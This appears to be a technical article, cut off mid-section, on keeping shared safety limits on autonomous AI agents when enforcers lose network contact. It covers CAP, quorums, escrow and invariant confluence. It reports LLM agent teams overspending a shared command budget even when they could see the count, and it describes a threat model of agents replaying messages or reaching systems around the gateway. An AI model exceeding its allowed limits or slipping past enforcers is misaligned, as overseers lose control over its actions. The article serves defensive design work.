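# Keeping safety limits on autonomous agents cut off from the network: what can be enforced locally, and at what cost to global consistency

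## Partitions, limits and local enforcement

An autonomous agent is a program that works on a task by issuing its own commands to other systems, such as commands to restart servers, delete files or pay invoices. Many agents now use large language models, and one organisation may run hundreds of agents in several places. Some of the limits that operators set apply to a single act, such as a ban on deleting a customer's only backup. Others apply to the agents' combined actions, and these are difficult to enforce when the network fails.

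Suppose an operator allows its agents a total of 100 irreversible changes a day, such as wiping a disk. The agents run at four sites, A, B, C and D, and each site has its own *enforcer*, a trusted program that admits or refuses each action an agent proposes. While the network works, an enforcer checks the running total with the others before it admits a change, so no site admits a 101st. By noon the agents have made 60 changes, and then the links between all four sites fail. Every enforcer's record shows that 40 changes remain. How many of them may the enforcer at A admit?

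If A admits 40, and B, C and D apply the same rule, the day can end with 60 + 4 × 40 = 220 changes. If none of them admits any, the limit holds but 40 permitted changes go unused. In general, if the limit is L, the agents have used u of it when the links break, and k isolated groups each use up what their records show as left, the total is u + k(L − u), which exceeds the limit by (k − 1)(L − u). The excess is largest when the links break early. Four sites that lose contact at midnight can make 400 changes, even though each enforcer's log shows a total within the limit.

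A common cause can lead all four sites to claim the remainder at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per order, for a company willing to bear $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. A price alert then prompted all of them to buy. Every order passed its own agent's checks, but the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. The size of the excess depends heavily on the chosen parameters (the alert raised each agent's rate of proposals a hundredfold, and a fleet of ten stayed within the limit). The paper's solution, a shared ledger that every purchase must clear, kept every run of this simulation within the limit. But it requires "strongly consistent" budget authorities, meaning that every check uses the same up-to-date balance, which is not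 possible when the network is broken.

### Partitions and invariants

A *partition* is a period in which some parts of a system cannot exchange messages with others, though each part may keep running. *Distributed Systems Challenges in Wildland Firefighting Environments*, a NASA memo (Dunn and Goodloe, 2025), describes one caused by a 2021 wildfire in California. The fire destroyed the radio repeater on Ironside Mountain, and people on one side of the ridge could not talk to people on the other until crews reached the mountain and set up a temporary station.

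The sites that can still reach one another during a partition form a *component*. If only the A–B link and the C–D link survive, the components are {A, B} and {C, D}, and the two enforcers inside each can still keep a joint count. Real failures can also be partial partitions, which disrupt communication between some machines in a cluster but not all (Alkhatib et al., 2022). For example, A may reach B and B may reach C while nothing passes directly between A and C. The three still form one component if B relays messages, but otherwise the sites can't be divided into components.

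An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches. A *local invariant* is one that an enforcer can check from the state of its own site, for example that no agent at A deletes a backup less than a week old. The truth of a *global invariant* depends on the state of several sites together. Write x for the number of changes made at each site, and the daily limit becomes

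x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D ≤ 100.

The enforcer at A has an exact figure for x_A, and that settles very little: 30 changes at A fit a total of 70 and a total of 130 equally well. To find out which it is, the enforcer needs *coordination*, an exchange of messages with other sites before it admits an action. (A cap of 25 on A's agents alone would be a local invariant, and four such caps would together guarantee the global one. Database researchers call this kind of advance division escrow.)

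### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort requirements into safety properties (nothing bad happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). A safety property in this technical sense need not involve danger to anyone.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the distinction formally. It treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite opening sequence that cannot be extended to an execution in P. The daily limit is a safety property because an execution that breaks it contains a 101st change on some day, and nothing that happens later can undo that. P is a liveness property if every finite opening sequence can be extended to an execution in P. "Every request eventually gets approval" is a liveness property because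 approval may still come, however long an agent has waited. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

By definition, a safety property can never require that something happen without setting a deadline, because however long we wait, it could still happen later. A cap on changes requires no action, so an enforcer that refuses every request perfectly keeps a limit of 100, or even of zero. Engineers run into this problem in practice. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a checking layer for language-model agents that repair cloud infrastructure. In the first pilot, with 40 cases and five models, a strict checker let through no unsafe actions, but it also let through none of the repairs in the 19 incidents that called for one. The pilot is small and He and Yu labelled their own test cases, but measuring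 safety alone would not have revealed the problem.

So a safety limit must be paired with a requirement that the agent do useful work, and during a partition the two can conflict. Dunn and Goodloe give the example of firefighting aircraft that drop thousands of gallons from low altitude, enough to crush a vehicle. Their safety property forbids a drop unless position data no more than 30 seconds old puts ground crews at least 100 feet outside the drop zone. Their liveness property requires the aircraft to take off and make the drop within 20 minutes of a request. If smoke blocks the GPS signal or the fire destroys a radio tower, the crew must give up one property or the other. The CAP theorem formalizes a conflict of this sort and proves that no system can guarantee both properties during a partition.

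The 20-minute rule is also a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because at minute 21 nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Agents usually need an answer while it is still useful, and a rule that only requires one "eventually" doesn't guarantee that. An enforcer that holds every request until the network returns will satisfy such a rule, provided the network does return, but may still let all 40 of the day's remaining changes lapse at midnight.

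### Three links that fail separately

"The network is down" is too coarse a description of what happens at the four sites, because three different connections are at stake.

- **Enforcer to enforcer.** This link carries the counts from which each site works out the total.
- **Enforcer to central authority.** The authority is whatever office or server sets the limit, changes the rules and withdraws permissions.
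- **Agent to the outside world.** Along this link an admitted change takes effect.

Designs for policing agents already separate local enforcement from coordination. In *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a checkpoint examines each action before it takes effect, while a separate control plane keeps the policies and records. In Zhu and Wang's *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), the issuer of a budget need not be online each time an agent spends from it. An online coordinator may be needed only to enlarge a budget, take part of it back, or move it between zones.

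If only the link to the central authority fails, the four enforcers can still add up their counts and stop at 100, but they will miss any new instructions. If the enforcers can't reach one another but can each reach the authority, the authority can keep the count for all of them. If the agents are cut off from the outside world, no new change they propose can take effect, so only changes already in transit could exceed the limit.

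A partition causes trouble only when the agents can still act but their enforcers cannot communicate, either directly or through the centre. This is quite common, because the systems an agent acts on are often in the same building. An agent that manages machines at site A reaches them over that site's own wiring, so it can still wipe their disks after a digger cuts the cable to the other three sites.

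### Why silence is ambiguous

An enforcer might do better if it could tell what had gone wrong. Suppose D requests A's current count and gets no reply. A's enforcer may have crashed, in which case it will admit nothing more until someone restarts it, and others can use whatever A would have used. A may instead be working normally behind a cut cable and still admitting changes. Or the reply may be on a slow link and arrive a second after D stops waiting.

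D has the same evidence in all three cases: one message sent, none received. Any fixed rule that D applies to that evidence therefore produces the same decision in all three. A longer wait does not help if message delay has no known bound, because for every waiting time there is a possible delay that exceeds it. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), built their well-known theorem on a model with this feature. It makes no assumption about how fast processes run or how long messages take, and a process in it cannot tell whether another has died or is merely very slow. (The theorem itself is about agreement: in that model, no protocol can guarantee that processes will reach a common decision if even one of them may stop.)

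Zhu and Wang apply the same reasoning to spending. Suppose a controller sends a paid request, gets no reply, and refunds the money to the budget after a timeout. The refund is correct if the request never ran, but if it ran and only the reply is late, the refund lets an agent spend the same money twice. The controller can't tell the two cases apart, whatever timeout it uses.

Tests on real software show the ambiguity on a small scale. In InfoQ's *Jepsen*, a series of experiments on databases under network failure, a client sent 1,000 writes to a PostgreSQL database and received 950 acknowledgements, but the database held 952 of the writes. Writes 217 and 218 had both produced an input/output error at the client, but only 218 was in the database. A client that receives this kind of network error therefore can't tell from the error whether the write succeeded.

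Either a second source of evidence or a guarantee about time would resolve the ambiguity. He and Yu discuss a database whose primary copy stops answering. If the primary has crashed, an agent should promote a standby. If a partition has hidden it, promotion leaves two primaries accepting conflicting writes, which engineers call split-brain. Their system looks for evidence over other physical routes, such as a separate management connection, and allows a change only if it is safe in every fault scenario that the evidence has not ruled out. This approach works as long as the other routes survive.

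If messages were guaranteed to take no more than two seconds each way, and a live enforcer always answered within one, then five seconds of silence would prove that A had stopped. Fischer and colleagues point to realistic timing assumptions as a way forward. These are of little help for a limit that has to hold during partitions, since a partition breaks them. Without other evidence, D has to proceed as if A were alive and spending. It has to do the same when the link is only slow, so this caution has a drawback even when no partition occurs.

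### Replicas and merging

Systems that must keep working through a partition usually give each site a *replica*, its own copy of the shared data. Each site reads and updates its replica without contacting the others, and the sites exchange their replicas' contents when they can. If two replicas differ, a rule for *merging* combines them.

A plain replicated counter shows how this works. Each site stores four numbers, one per site, and raises only its own. When it receives another site's four numbers, it keeps the larger value in each position. The total is the sum of the four. Dunn and Goodloe describe nearly the same rule for vector clocks, which track the order of events across machines. Because sites keep the larger value instead of adding the two, a message that arrives twice or out of order does no harm.

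Suppose the counter in the example stands at (20, 15, 10, 15) at noon, a total of 60 changes, and the network splits into {A, B} and {C, D}. In the afternoon, A admits 20 more changes and B admits 10, so their replicas reach (40, 25, 10, 15), a total of 90. C and D admit 15 each, so their replicas reach (20, 15, 25, 30), also a total of 90. Each component's count is under the limit. When the links return, the replicas merge to (40, 25, 25, 30), a total of 120.

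The counter's figure of 120 is correct. But enforcing a limit requires an upper bound, and the number a site holds for another site is only a lower bound, because the other site's count may have risen since its last message.

Cruder merge rules can lose even the record of what the agents did. Zhu and Wang describe two disconnected branches that each have a record of one remaining unit, spend it and record zero. If the merge keeps only the latest value, the result is zero, which looks valid even though two units were spent. In the InfoQ experiments, a database that kept only the latest version of a set lost 1,815 of 1,985 acknowledged writes in one partition test. With a merge that took the union of the two versions, all 2,000 writes survived. Good merging preserves the history of the agents' actions, but it can't undo an action such as wiping a disk.

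### The trust assumption

All of this assumes that the enforcers follow their rules, but not that the agents do. In Zhu and Wang's threat model, an agent, the model behind it or the text it reads may be malicious or confused. Agents may replay old messages, ask for overlapping budgets or withhold notice that a task is finished, but they cannot forge the enforcers' signatures or alter the enforcers' records. He and Yu make the same division, keeping every language model outside the trusted part of the system. They also do not count agreement among agents as evidence, since models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

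For now, we assume that the enforcers at A, B, C and D work as designed but have incomplete information. Zhu and Wang also require that an agent have no route to a protected system except through the *gateway*, the checkpoint an action must pass before it changes anything outside. Otherwise, an agent with its own administrator password can exceed the limit even when every enforcer works as designed.

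## Why a shared limit cannot be both kept and fully usable during a partition

When the four enforcers lost contact at noon with 40 changes left, one of the two obvious rules let the total reach 220, and the other left all 40 changes unused. Two impossibility results show how much better any other rule could do. The better known is the CAP theorem, but it concerns shared data in general and does not quite cover a numerical limit, so that case needs a separate argument.

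### The CAP theorem

In a 2000 talk, Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) defined these terms precisely and proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

*Consistency* here means linearizability: operations appear to take effect one at a time, and any operation that finishes before another starts takes effect first. So once a write has finished, any later read must return the new value or a newer one. *Availability* means that every request to a working site gets a response other than an error message, though the definition sets no deadline. *Partition tolerance* means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between sites.

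The proof needs only one shared number and two groups of sites. Let the number be the day's count of changes, which stands at 60, and suppose the network loses every message between {A, B} and {C, D}. Consider three runs of the same system:

1. A client at A writes 61. No message crosses the divide, but availability requires the write to finish anyway.
2. Nobody writes anything, and a client at D reads the count. Availability requires an answer, and the only correct one is 60.
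3. The write at A finishes, and then the read at D begins. D has received exactly the same messages as in run 2, so it returns 60 again. Linearizability requires 61.

Whatever the algorithm, it must break one of its guarantees in one of these runs.

Gilbert and Lynch prove the same result even for a network in which every site has a timer and every message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. But timers do allow a weaker guarantee, that a site's answers are wrong only if messages have been lost. A site can wait for the longest possible round trip (five seconds in the earlier example) and, if no reply comes, conclude that the network has lost a message. Only then does it return a figure that may be out of date. Without timers this guarantee is impossible, because a site that must eventually answer may do so just before a slow message arrives.

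### Why "pick two of three" misleads

Operators can't rule out network partitions, so they can't give up partition tolerance to keep consistency and availability. Engineers often shorten the theorem to "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick two", which wrongly suggests that they can. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) points out that consistency and availability describe what an algorithm does, while partition tolerance describes the conditions under which it has to work. If designers assume that partitions never happen and one does, their algorithm may fail in arbitrary ways, including by losing data.

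Brewer (2012), in *CAP Twelve Years Later*, also calls the slogan misleading. He argues that partitions are rare and that there is little reason to give up either property while the network works. The choice can also vary within a system by operation, data or user. During a partition, an enforcer at D could let agents read yesterday's logs but not wipe disks.

Kleppmann also objects to the formal definitions. The definition of availability sets no deadline for a response, so if every partition eventually ends, a system can satisfy it by waiting for the repair. The 2002 proof therefore works only if partitions can last forever. The definition also exempts failed sites, so an algorithm could technically achieve availability by shutting down every site in the smaller group. And it classes a very reliable system as unavailable if all writes go through one leader and a single client can't reach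 it, however good the system's uptime record. Kleppmann concludes that engineers should stop using CAP to justify design decisions.

The first of these objections matters less for the daily limit, because agents need an answer by midnight at the latest. Once requests have a deadline, the proof only requires a partition that outlasts the write and the read, and an afternoon is long enough. Kleppmann's criticism of the word "availability" matters more, because the theorem does not measure how many requests a system serves. An operator therefore can't use it to estimate how much work a given design would lose.

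### Consistency costs time even when the network works

CAP applies only when messages go missing. The database researcher Daniel Abadi added that consistency also slows normal operation, because sites have to wait for one another. He called the combined trade-off PACELC: if there is a Partition, designers choose between Availability and Consistency; Else, they choose between Latency and Consistency. *NoSQL Databases* (2020), a survey, cites a formal proof of PACELC.

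Kleppmann collects older results on the minimum time that operations take under different consistency models. For a linearizable register (a single shared value that clients read and write), reads and writes each take at least half the difference between the slowest and fastest possible message delays. If messages take between 20 and 100 milliseconds, that is at least 40 milliseconds per operation. Sequential consistency requires one common order of operations, but that order need not match real time. Under it, the time for a read plus the time for a write must be at least one message delay, so designers can make one immediate if the other takes at least the full delay. Causal consistency requires only that no site see an update before the updates it depended on, and its operations don't have to wait for the network.

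A partition is then an extreme case of delay. If the links fail at noon and return at six, a message sent at noon takes six hours, and so may any operation that has to wait for it. No program waits indefinitely, so it needs a timeout. According to Brewer, the real decision comes when the timeout expires and the program must either cancel the operation or go ahead without agreement. Retrying only postpones that choice. Whether a delay counts as a partition therefore depends partly on the timeout the operator sets. If the timeout is short, an enforcer will switch to its partition rules when the network is merely slow, possibly while the enforcer at the other end still treats the link as working.

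### From shared data to a shared limit

Four sites can keep a shared limit of 100 during a partition if each enforces its own cap of 25. Any figure a site gives for the day's total may be stale during the partition, which breaks linearizability, the form of consistency used in the CAP theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether the sites can keep the limit, because they can do so without an accurate, up-to-date count at every site.

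CAP's notion of availability is too weak here. "Refused" is a valid response, so even an enforcer that refuses every request counts as available. Operators want to know whether enforcers can be required to *approve* requests while there is still room under the limit.

Zhu and Wang prove that they cannot. Suppose the agents have used 99 of the day's 100 changes, and both A's and B's records show one left. Nobody has assigned this last unit to either site. Then A and B lose contact. Zhu and Wang show that no protocol can guarantee both of the following:

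- *Local availability.* Whichever site receives a request for the unit must approve it, using only its own records.
- *Global conservation.* In every possible execution, at most one change uses the unit.

The proof again compares three executions. In the first, only A receives a request, and local availability requires it to approve. In the second, only B receives a request, and B must approve. In the third, both receive requests during the same partition. When A decides, it has the same records and has received the same messages as in the first execution, so it approves. B approves for the same reason. The agents make two changes when only one unit remains, which brings the total to 101, one over the limit.

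The argument does not depend on faulty equipment. It holds even if neither site ever crashes and both have perfectly reliable storage. It also doesn't depend on what a read returns or on which request came first, so switching from linearizability to a weaker kind of consistency offers no way around it. (Some rules other than numerical caps do escape, namely those with a property called invariant confluence: states that separate groups reach without breaking the rule can always be merged without breaking it.)

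The same reasoning extends to more units and more sites. Take the noon partition, with 40 changes left and all four sites isolated, and suppose each enforcer follows a fixed rule. Let n_A be the largest number of further changes that A would ever admit before the links return, whatever requests arrived there, and define n_B, n_C and n_D in the same way. No site can see what the others are doing, so all four could reach their maximum in the same afternoon. The limit is therefore safe only if

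n_A + n_B + n_C + n_D ≤ 40.

So any rule that keeps the limit in effect divides the remaining 40 among the sites. It can give everything to one site, 10 to each, or nothing to any of them, but it cannot make all 40 available at every site.

### Would a random choice help?

Zhu and Wang argue that the sites cannot avoid the collision by approving at random, because if some coin tosses lead A to approve and others lead B to approve, both approve in some execution. This is correct if each site tosses its own coin. If the sites share a coin, the tosses that lead A to approve may be exactly those that stop B from approving, so the general case needs a calculation.

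Let p be the probability that A approves when it alone receives a request for the last unit, and q the corresponding probability for B. A can't tell whether B has also received a request, so p stays the same if both have, and so does q. Then

P(both approve) = p + q − P(at least one approves) ≥ p + q − 1,

because no probability exceeds 1. If each site approves 90% of lone requests, then both approve at least 80% of the time when both receive one. A limit that must never fail requires p + q ≤ 1.

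Private coins perform much worse than this bound allows. If the two sites choose independently, both approve with probability pq, which is zero only if one site never approves. If the operator accepts a 1% chance of double approval and both sites approve with equal probability, each can approve only 10% of lone requests, even though approving a lone request does no harm. Over 100 partitions in which both sites receive a request, that 1% chance becomes about a 63% chance of at least one violation.

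Unequal probabilities do better. If A always approves and B approves one request in a hundred, the chance of double approval is still 1%, but p + q rises from 0.2 to 1.01. The inequality above makes this the highest sum possible with a 1% ceiling on double approval, however the sites coordinate their coins. But this scheme is nearly the same as giving the unit to A.

If the sites toss a coin together before the partition and let A use the unit on heads and B on tails, they reach p = q = 1/2 without any violation. But this only assigns the unit in advance by chance, because once the coin has landed, the unit belongs to one site and the other must refuse. The coin may make the assignment fairer. With four sites, the approval probabilities must still add up to at most 1, so they average at most one in four.

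### What can be given up

Every workable design gives up part of what Zhu and Wang's proposition requires. The simplest gives up local availability: all enforcers refuse irreversible changes until the links return. This requires no preparation, but it wastes the rest of the day's allowance. The loss is small if the work can wait. In Brewer's credit card example, a system can record the order during the partition and charge the card afterwards, and the customer sees only that the order has gone in. Queuing the request does not help an agent that needs to isolate a failing machine before the links return.

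#### Letting the majority continue

A less drastic design lets one component continue and stops the others. It must ensure that two components never both continue. The usual solution is to require a *quorum*, a set of sites large enough that any two such sets overlap, such as a majority. If an enforcer must record each change at more than half of all sites before admitting it, any later majority includes at least one site with a record of that change.

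The majority has to be of all the sites on the list, not just those that answer, so with four sites it takes three. If D loses contact with the rest, A, B and C can go on using all 40 remaining changes while D uses none. This is safe whether D has crashed or is still running behind a cut cable, provided D's enforcer obeys the rule, because it can't admit anything without two of the others, and they already have a record of whatever it admitted before the cut.

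The sites in the majority must also agree on the order of requests, so that two of them don't each admit a different change as the day's hundredth. This is an instance of *consensus*, in which each site proposes a value and all of them must eventually output the same one of those values. Because of Fischer and colleagues' impossibility theorem, practical protocols guarantee agreement but don't guarantee that the sites will reach a decision. They may stall while the network is unreliable, and they resume when it stabilizes.

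*Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) reviews how well the network must behave for sites to reach consensus. If message timing eventually becomes regular for long enough, the sites can agree as long as fewer than half of them crash. A system that must survive f crashes needs at least f + 2 well-timed rounds of messages, and that many is enough, so five enforcers that must tolerate two crashes need four rounds. If the system must tolerate half or more of the sites crashing, consensus is impossible, because if two sites out of four could decide alone, the other two could as well, and a partition between the pairs might lead them to decide differently.

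How much a quorum restricts changes depends on where the network breaks. If it splits into {A, B} and {C, D}, neither side has three sites, so nobody can make a change. A fifth site that only votes and has no agents of its own would give one side the third vote it needs, unless it lost contact with both sides. When all four sites are isolated, as in the original example, the majority rule is no better than refusing all changes everywhere. The rule also takes no account of need, so the majority side may have nothing to do while the one urgent repair is at D, on the minority side.

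#### Counting at a single place

In another design, one designated site holds the count and all the others forward their requests to it. Gilbert and Lynch describe the general form of this design. Brewer calls such a site the data's home node and notes that operations can typically proceed there during a partition, but not elsewhere.

This works especially well if the count is kept where the effects occur. Suppose agents at all four sites wipe disks in a single data centre, and every command passes through one gateway there. The gateway can count the commands. An agent that loses contact with the gateway can't use the allowance, but it couldn't have wiped a disk anyway, so the limit blocks no work that the broken link doesn't already block.

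The disks in the running example are at four different sites, so this advantage disappears. If the count is kept at A, D's agents can still reach the machines in their own building but can't get permission to change them. Also, if A's enforcer crashes, all four sites stop, whereas a majority scheme with four sites would survive the loss of any one.

#### Assigning units or accepting violations

Zhu and Wang avoid this contradiction by assigning each unit to one site before the partition. The last unit is then already allocated, so only its holder has to approve a request for it. However, a site may run out of units while another site that it can't reach still has unused ones.

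The table compares these designs for the noon partition, when 40 changes are left. Each entry gives the maximum number of changes that the agents in each group can still make.

| Sites that can still communicate | Majority of four | Count kept at A | 10 units assigned to each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C together; D alone | A, B, C: 40; D: 0 | A, B, C: 40; D: 0 | A, B, C: 30; D: 10 |
| A, B together; C, D together | 0 everywhere | A, B: 40; C, D: 0 | A, B: 20; C, D: 20 |
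| All four alone | 0 everywhere | A: 40; others: 0 | 10 each |

No row adds up to more than 40 under any design, as the inequality requires. The design that wastes least depends on where the requests arrive. If all four sites are isolated and A alone has 30 urgent changes to make, a count at A allows all of them, an equal division allows 10, and the majority rule allows none. If each site has 10, the equal division allows all 40 and a count at A allows only 10.

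The remaining option is to let the sites' combined use exceed the shared limit by an amount the operator can tolerate. Banks do this when a cash machine that has lost its connection still pays out small sums. This approach suits harm that can be undone later, such as an overdraft the bank can recover, but not irreversible harm, such as wiping a disk that has no backup.

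## Which rules survive when separated groups act alone and then reconnect

Two isolated sites can't both be free to use the last unit of a shared allowance, but sites can enforce many other rules without coordinating. If agents may never open the payroll database, all four enforcers can keep applying that rule while the cables are cut, because nothing that happens at one site can make another site's decision wrong. *Invariant confluence* is a test for whether a rule needs coordination.

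### The test

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, developed the test for databases. It needs four ingredients:

- a *state*, which is a set of records;
- a list of permitted *operations*, each of which turns one state into another;
- a *merge rule*, written ⊔, which combines two states into one (in the basic version, it takes the union of their records);
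- an *invariant* I, which is either true or false of any given state.

A state is *valid* if I is true of it. It is *reachable* if some sequence of operations and merges leads to it from the initial state and every state along the way is valid too. The operations are *invariant confluent* with respect to I if D₁ ⊔ D₂ is valid for every two reachable states D₁ and D₂ with a common ancestor. Requiring a common ancestor excludes pairs that could never arise in the same system.

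If both copies of a customer's backup are at site A, one enforcer can apply a ban on deleting the last copy alone. If one copy is at A and the other is at B, the ban can fail when the link is cut. A deletes its copy because its replica shows another at B, and B deletes its copy for the same reason. Each replica still lists one backup, so both are valid, but the merged state lists none. Bailis and colleagues give a similar example with user accounts, where two operations that remove different users can break the rule that a database always has at least one user.

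### The theorem and its proof

Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can keep every replica valid at all times and also have the three properties below if and only if its operations are invariant confluent with respect to I.

- *Coordination-freedom.* Whether an operation goes through depends only on the data it reads in its own replica.
- *Transactional availability.* An operation succeeds unless it cancels itself or would break the invariant in its own replica.
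- *Convergence.* If new writes stop and two servers can communicate, they eventually hold the same versions of whatever they both store.

The model also assumes that the initial state is valid, that the effects of a merge appear all at once, and that designers know the operations in advance. Above all, someone must have written down the invariant correctly and completely.

One direction of the proof constructs a system in which each site tries an operation on its own copy, keeps the result if it is valid, and cancels the operation otherwise. The sites exchange and merge copies whenever they can. The local check stops any operation from producing an invalid state, and confluence guarantees that no merge produces one.

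For the other direction, suppose the operations are not confluent, so two valid states, D₁ and D₂, have a common ancestor but an invalid merge. Bailis and colleagues show that well-chosen partitions can bring the system to any reachable state, so they can start from that ancestor. In one execution, an isolated site performs the operations that lead to D₁, and availability requires them to succeed. In another, an isolated site performs those that lead to D₂. In a third, two sites perform both sequences at once on opposite sides of a partition. Neither site can distinguish this from the execution in which it acted alone, so both finish. When the link returns, convergence requires the sites to merge D₁ and D₂, which produces an invalid state.

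The caps of 25 at each site are consistent with the theorem. Under those caps, A refuses its 26th change even when its record of the total shows room, and transactional availability for the shared limit would forbid that refusal. The operator has replaced the shared invariant, which fails the test, with four local invariants that pass. A failed test means that at least one pattern of requests and partitions produces a violation, though violations may still be rare.

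### Which database rules pass

Bailis and colleagues went through the constraints that databases commonly offer. Their verdicts depend on the operation as much as on the constraint:

| Constraint | Safe without coordination | Needs coordination |
|---|---|---|
| A field must, or must not, hold a certain value | Any operation | None |
| Values are unique | The system picks an unused value | A user picks a specific value |
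| Numbers run in sequence | None listed | Inserting a record |
| Every reference points to an existing record | Inserting; deleting a record together with everything that refers to it | Deleting a record alone |
| A counter stays above a threshold | Increasing it | Decreasing it |
| A counter stays below a threshold | Decreasing it | Increasing it |
| Indexes and stored totals match the data | Updating both together | None |
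| A collection has a fixed size | None listed | Changing the collection |

They then applied these findings to TPC-C, a standard benchmark that models a wholesale supplier. Ten of its twelve consistency conditions survive when servers act separately and later merge their changes. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence within each district. The prototype gave each order a temporary identifier and fetched the real number at the last moment, from a counter on a single server. It processed 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times the best earlier result. On eight servers it reached 640,000 per second, where conventional locking levelled off at about 40,000.

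These speeds are for a working network. In a partition, a client that could not reach the server with the counter could not complete an order. The high pass rate also may not carry over to agents. Nine of the fourteen other benchmark applications that Bailis and colleagues examined had no operations that touched integrity constraints, whereas operators of agents care a great deal about caps and exclusive roles, which mostly fail the test.

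### Eight rules for agents

Suppose each site keeps a growing set of records (actions, log entries, approvals, revocations) and the sites merge by union.

**Forbidden resources.** This rule passes because any forbidden action in the merged set would have come from one of the two replicas, which would already have been invalid. The same argument covers any rule that can be checked one record at a time. The argument assumes that the list of forbidden resources is fixed. If A adds a resource to the list while B's agents are using it, the rule behaves like a revocation.

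**Logging.** The rule "every action has a log entry" survives reconnection if the enforcer writes each action and its entry in one step, because merging the groups' records by union keeps every record. The rule fails if someone is allowed to delete log storage, because group A could delete a volume that looks empty while group B is writing to it.

**The two-approval rule** passes for the same reason, since the merged set contains every approval that either site relied on. Passing guarantees safety, but not that the action can go ahead. If one approver is at A and the other at D, neither site has both approvals, so the action has to wait. The rule fails if each pair of approvals is valid for only one action, because both sites can use the same pair while they are separated.

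**Unique identifiers.** If two disconnected sites each assign the next number after 60, both will issue ticket 61. If each adds its own prefix, A-61 and B-61 can't collide. The sites need distinct names in advance, and they lose the single unbroken sequence.

**The daily total.** This rule fails, as the case of the last unit has already shown.

**Copies of an agent.** A cap of N running copies fails in the same way, although stopping copies is always safe. Even replacing only dead copies can exceed the cap. Suppose N copies are running and one stops responding. A and B each record it as stopped and start a replacement, so the merged record shows N + 1 copies. If the unresponsive copy was still running, there are actually N + 2.

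**An exclusive role.** This is the case N = 1. Two sites that both find the role vacant can both fill it.

Suppose site A revokes an agent's permission at 2:00, and site B, which has not received the revocation, allows the agent to act at 2:01. This breaks a rule that forbids all actions after revocation. Each site can enforce a much weaker rule on its own, which forbids actions only at sites that have received the revocation. Bailis and colleagues note that guarantees of up-to-date reads are incompatible with transactional availability.

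| Rule | Permitted operations | Passes? | Smallest pair of histories that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent touches a forbidden resource | Any action; fixed list | Yes | None |
| Every action is logged | Add an action with its entry | Yes | None |
| | Also delete log volumes | No | A deletes a volume; B logs an action to it |
| Two approvals precede an action | Add approvals and actions | Yes | None |
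| | Same, but one action per pair of approvals | No | A and B each act on the same pair |
| Identifiers are unique | Issue numbers with a site prefix | Yes | None |
| | Issue any number | No | A issues 61; B issues 61 |
| At most 100 changes in total | Make changes | No | From 99, A makes one; B makes one |
| At most N copies run | Stop copies | Yes | None |
| | Start copies | No | From N − 1, A starts one; B starts one |
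| At most one agent holds a role | Give up the role | Yes | None |
| | Fill the role | No | From a vacancy, A appoints one agent; B appoints another |
| No action follows a revocation | Act and revoke | No | A revokes at 2:00; B admits an action at 2:01 |

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) states the result for caps as a proposition about AI agents. However large the shared budget, two agents that start from the same state can each stay within it but together exceed it. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, each can validly spend 6, for a total of 12. Heng links this to invariant confluence and concludes that agents that check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget.

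Heng also ran teams of three language-model agents on a task with a shared budget of 20 command runs. The teams overspent in all five trials. When every agent could see the live count, they still overspent in four of five. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st run, no team overspent. Five trials per condition is very few, and these agents were never cut off from one another. The experiment shows that seeing the total doesn't by itself stop agents from overspending, which is a separate problem from the one in the proposition.

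### When the merged record looks valid

The verdicts for agents assume that sites merge by union. Under another merge rule, a dangerous design can pass.

In Zhu and Wang's example, two branches each spend the last unit and record zero. If a merge keeps only the latest value, the rule "the remainder never falls below zero" holds in every replica and after every merge, even though the agents have used one unit twice. This illustrates a distinction in the classification by Bailis and colleagues, where assigning a value to a counter is safe under a threshold but decrementing it is not. Similarly, if a merge keeps only the latest appointment to an exclusive role, the record shows one holder, even though two agents gave orders while separated.

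The test is still useful for actions in the physical world, but operators should write the invariant about effects. The theorem guarantees only the invariant as written, and here that invariant describes a stored number. To describe effects instead, each irreversible change gets its own record with its own identifier, the merge is a union, and the invariant limits the set to 100 members. The daily limit then correctly fails the test, because separated groups can each stay within 100 changes and together exceed it.

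The disks are affected before the sites reconnect, so a rule that held only after the merge would come too late. With this form, a rule that passes the test holds in the world throughout the partition as well as afterwards, provided each site records every effect no later than it happens. The union of what all the sites have done at any moment is then exactly what a merge would produce.

Some merge rules also correct the data, for instance by cancelling one of two conflicting bookings. Bailis and colleagues say their framework could treat such corrections as part of a specialised merge. This is reasonable when the correction reverses the action's effect, but cancelling the record of a disk wipe doesn't restore the data.

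### Checking operations and merges separately

Invariant confluence takes a lot of work to check by hand because its definition covers every reachable pair of states. *Invariant Safety for Distributed Applications* (Nair, Petri and Shapiro, 2019) breaks that work into checks of single steps.

Their example is a state (n, m) with the rule n + m ≤ 10. One operation raises n by 1, another raises m by 1, and each is allowed only if the sum is at most 9 beforehand. The merge takes the larger value in each position. Each operation preserves the rule on its own, but merging can break it. From (4, 5), one replica can move to (5, 5) and another to (4, 6), and these merge to (5, 6), whose sum is 11.

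The method first works out what must be true of two states for their merge to be valid. Here the condition is

max(n, n′) + max(m, m′) ≤ 10.

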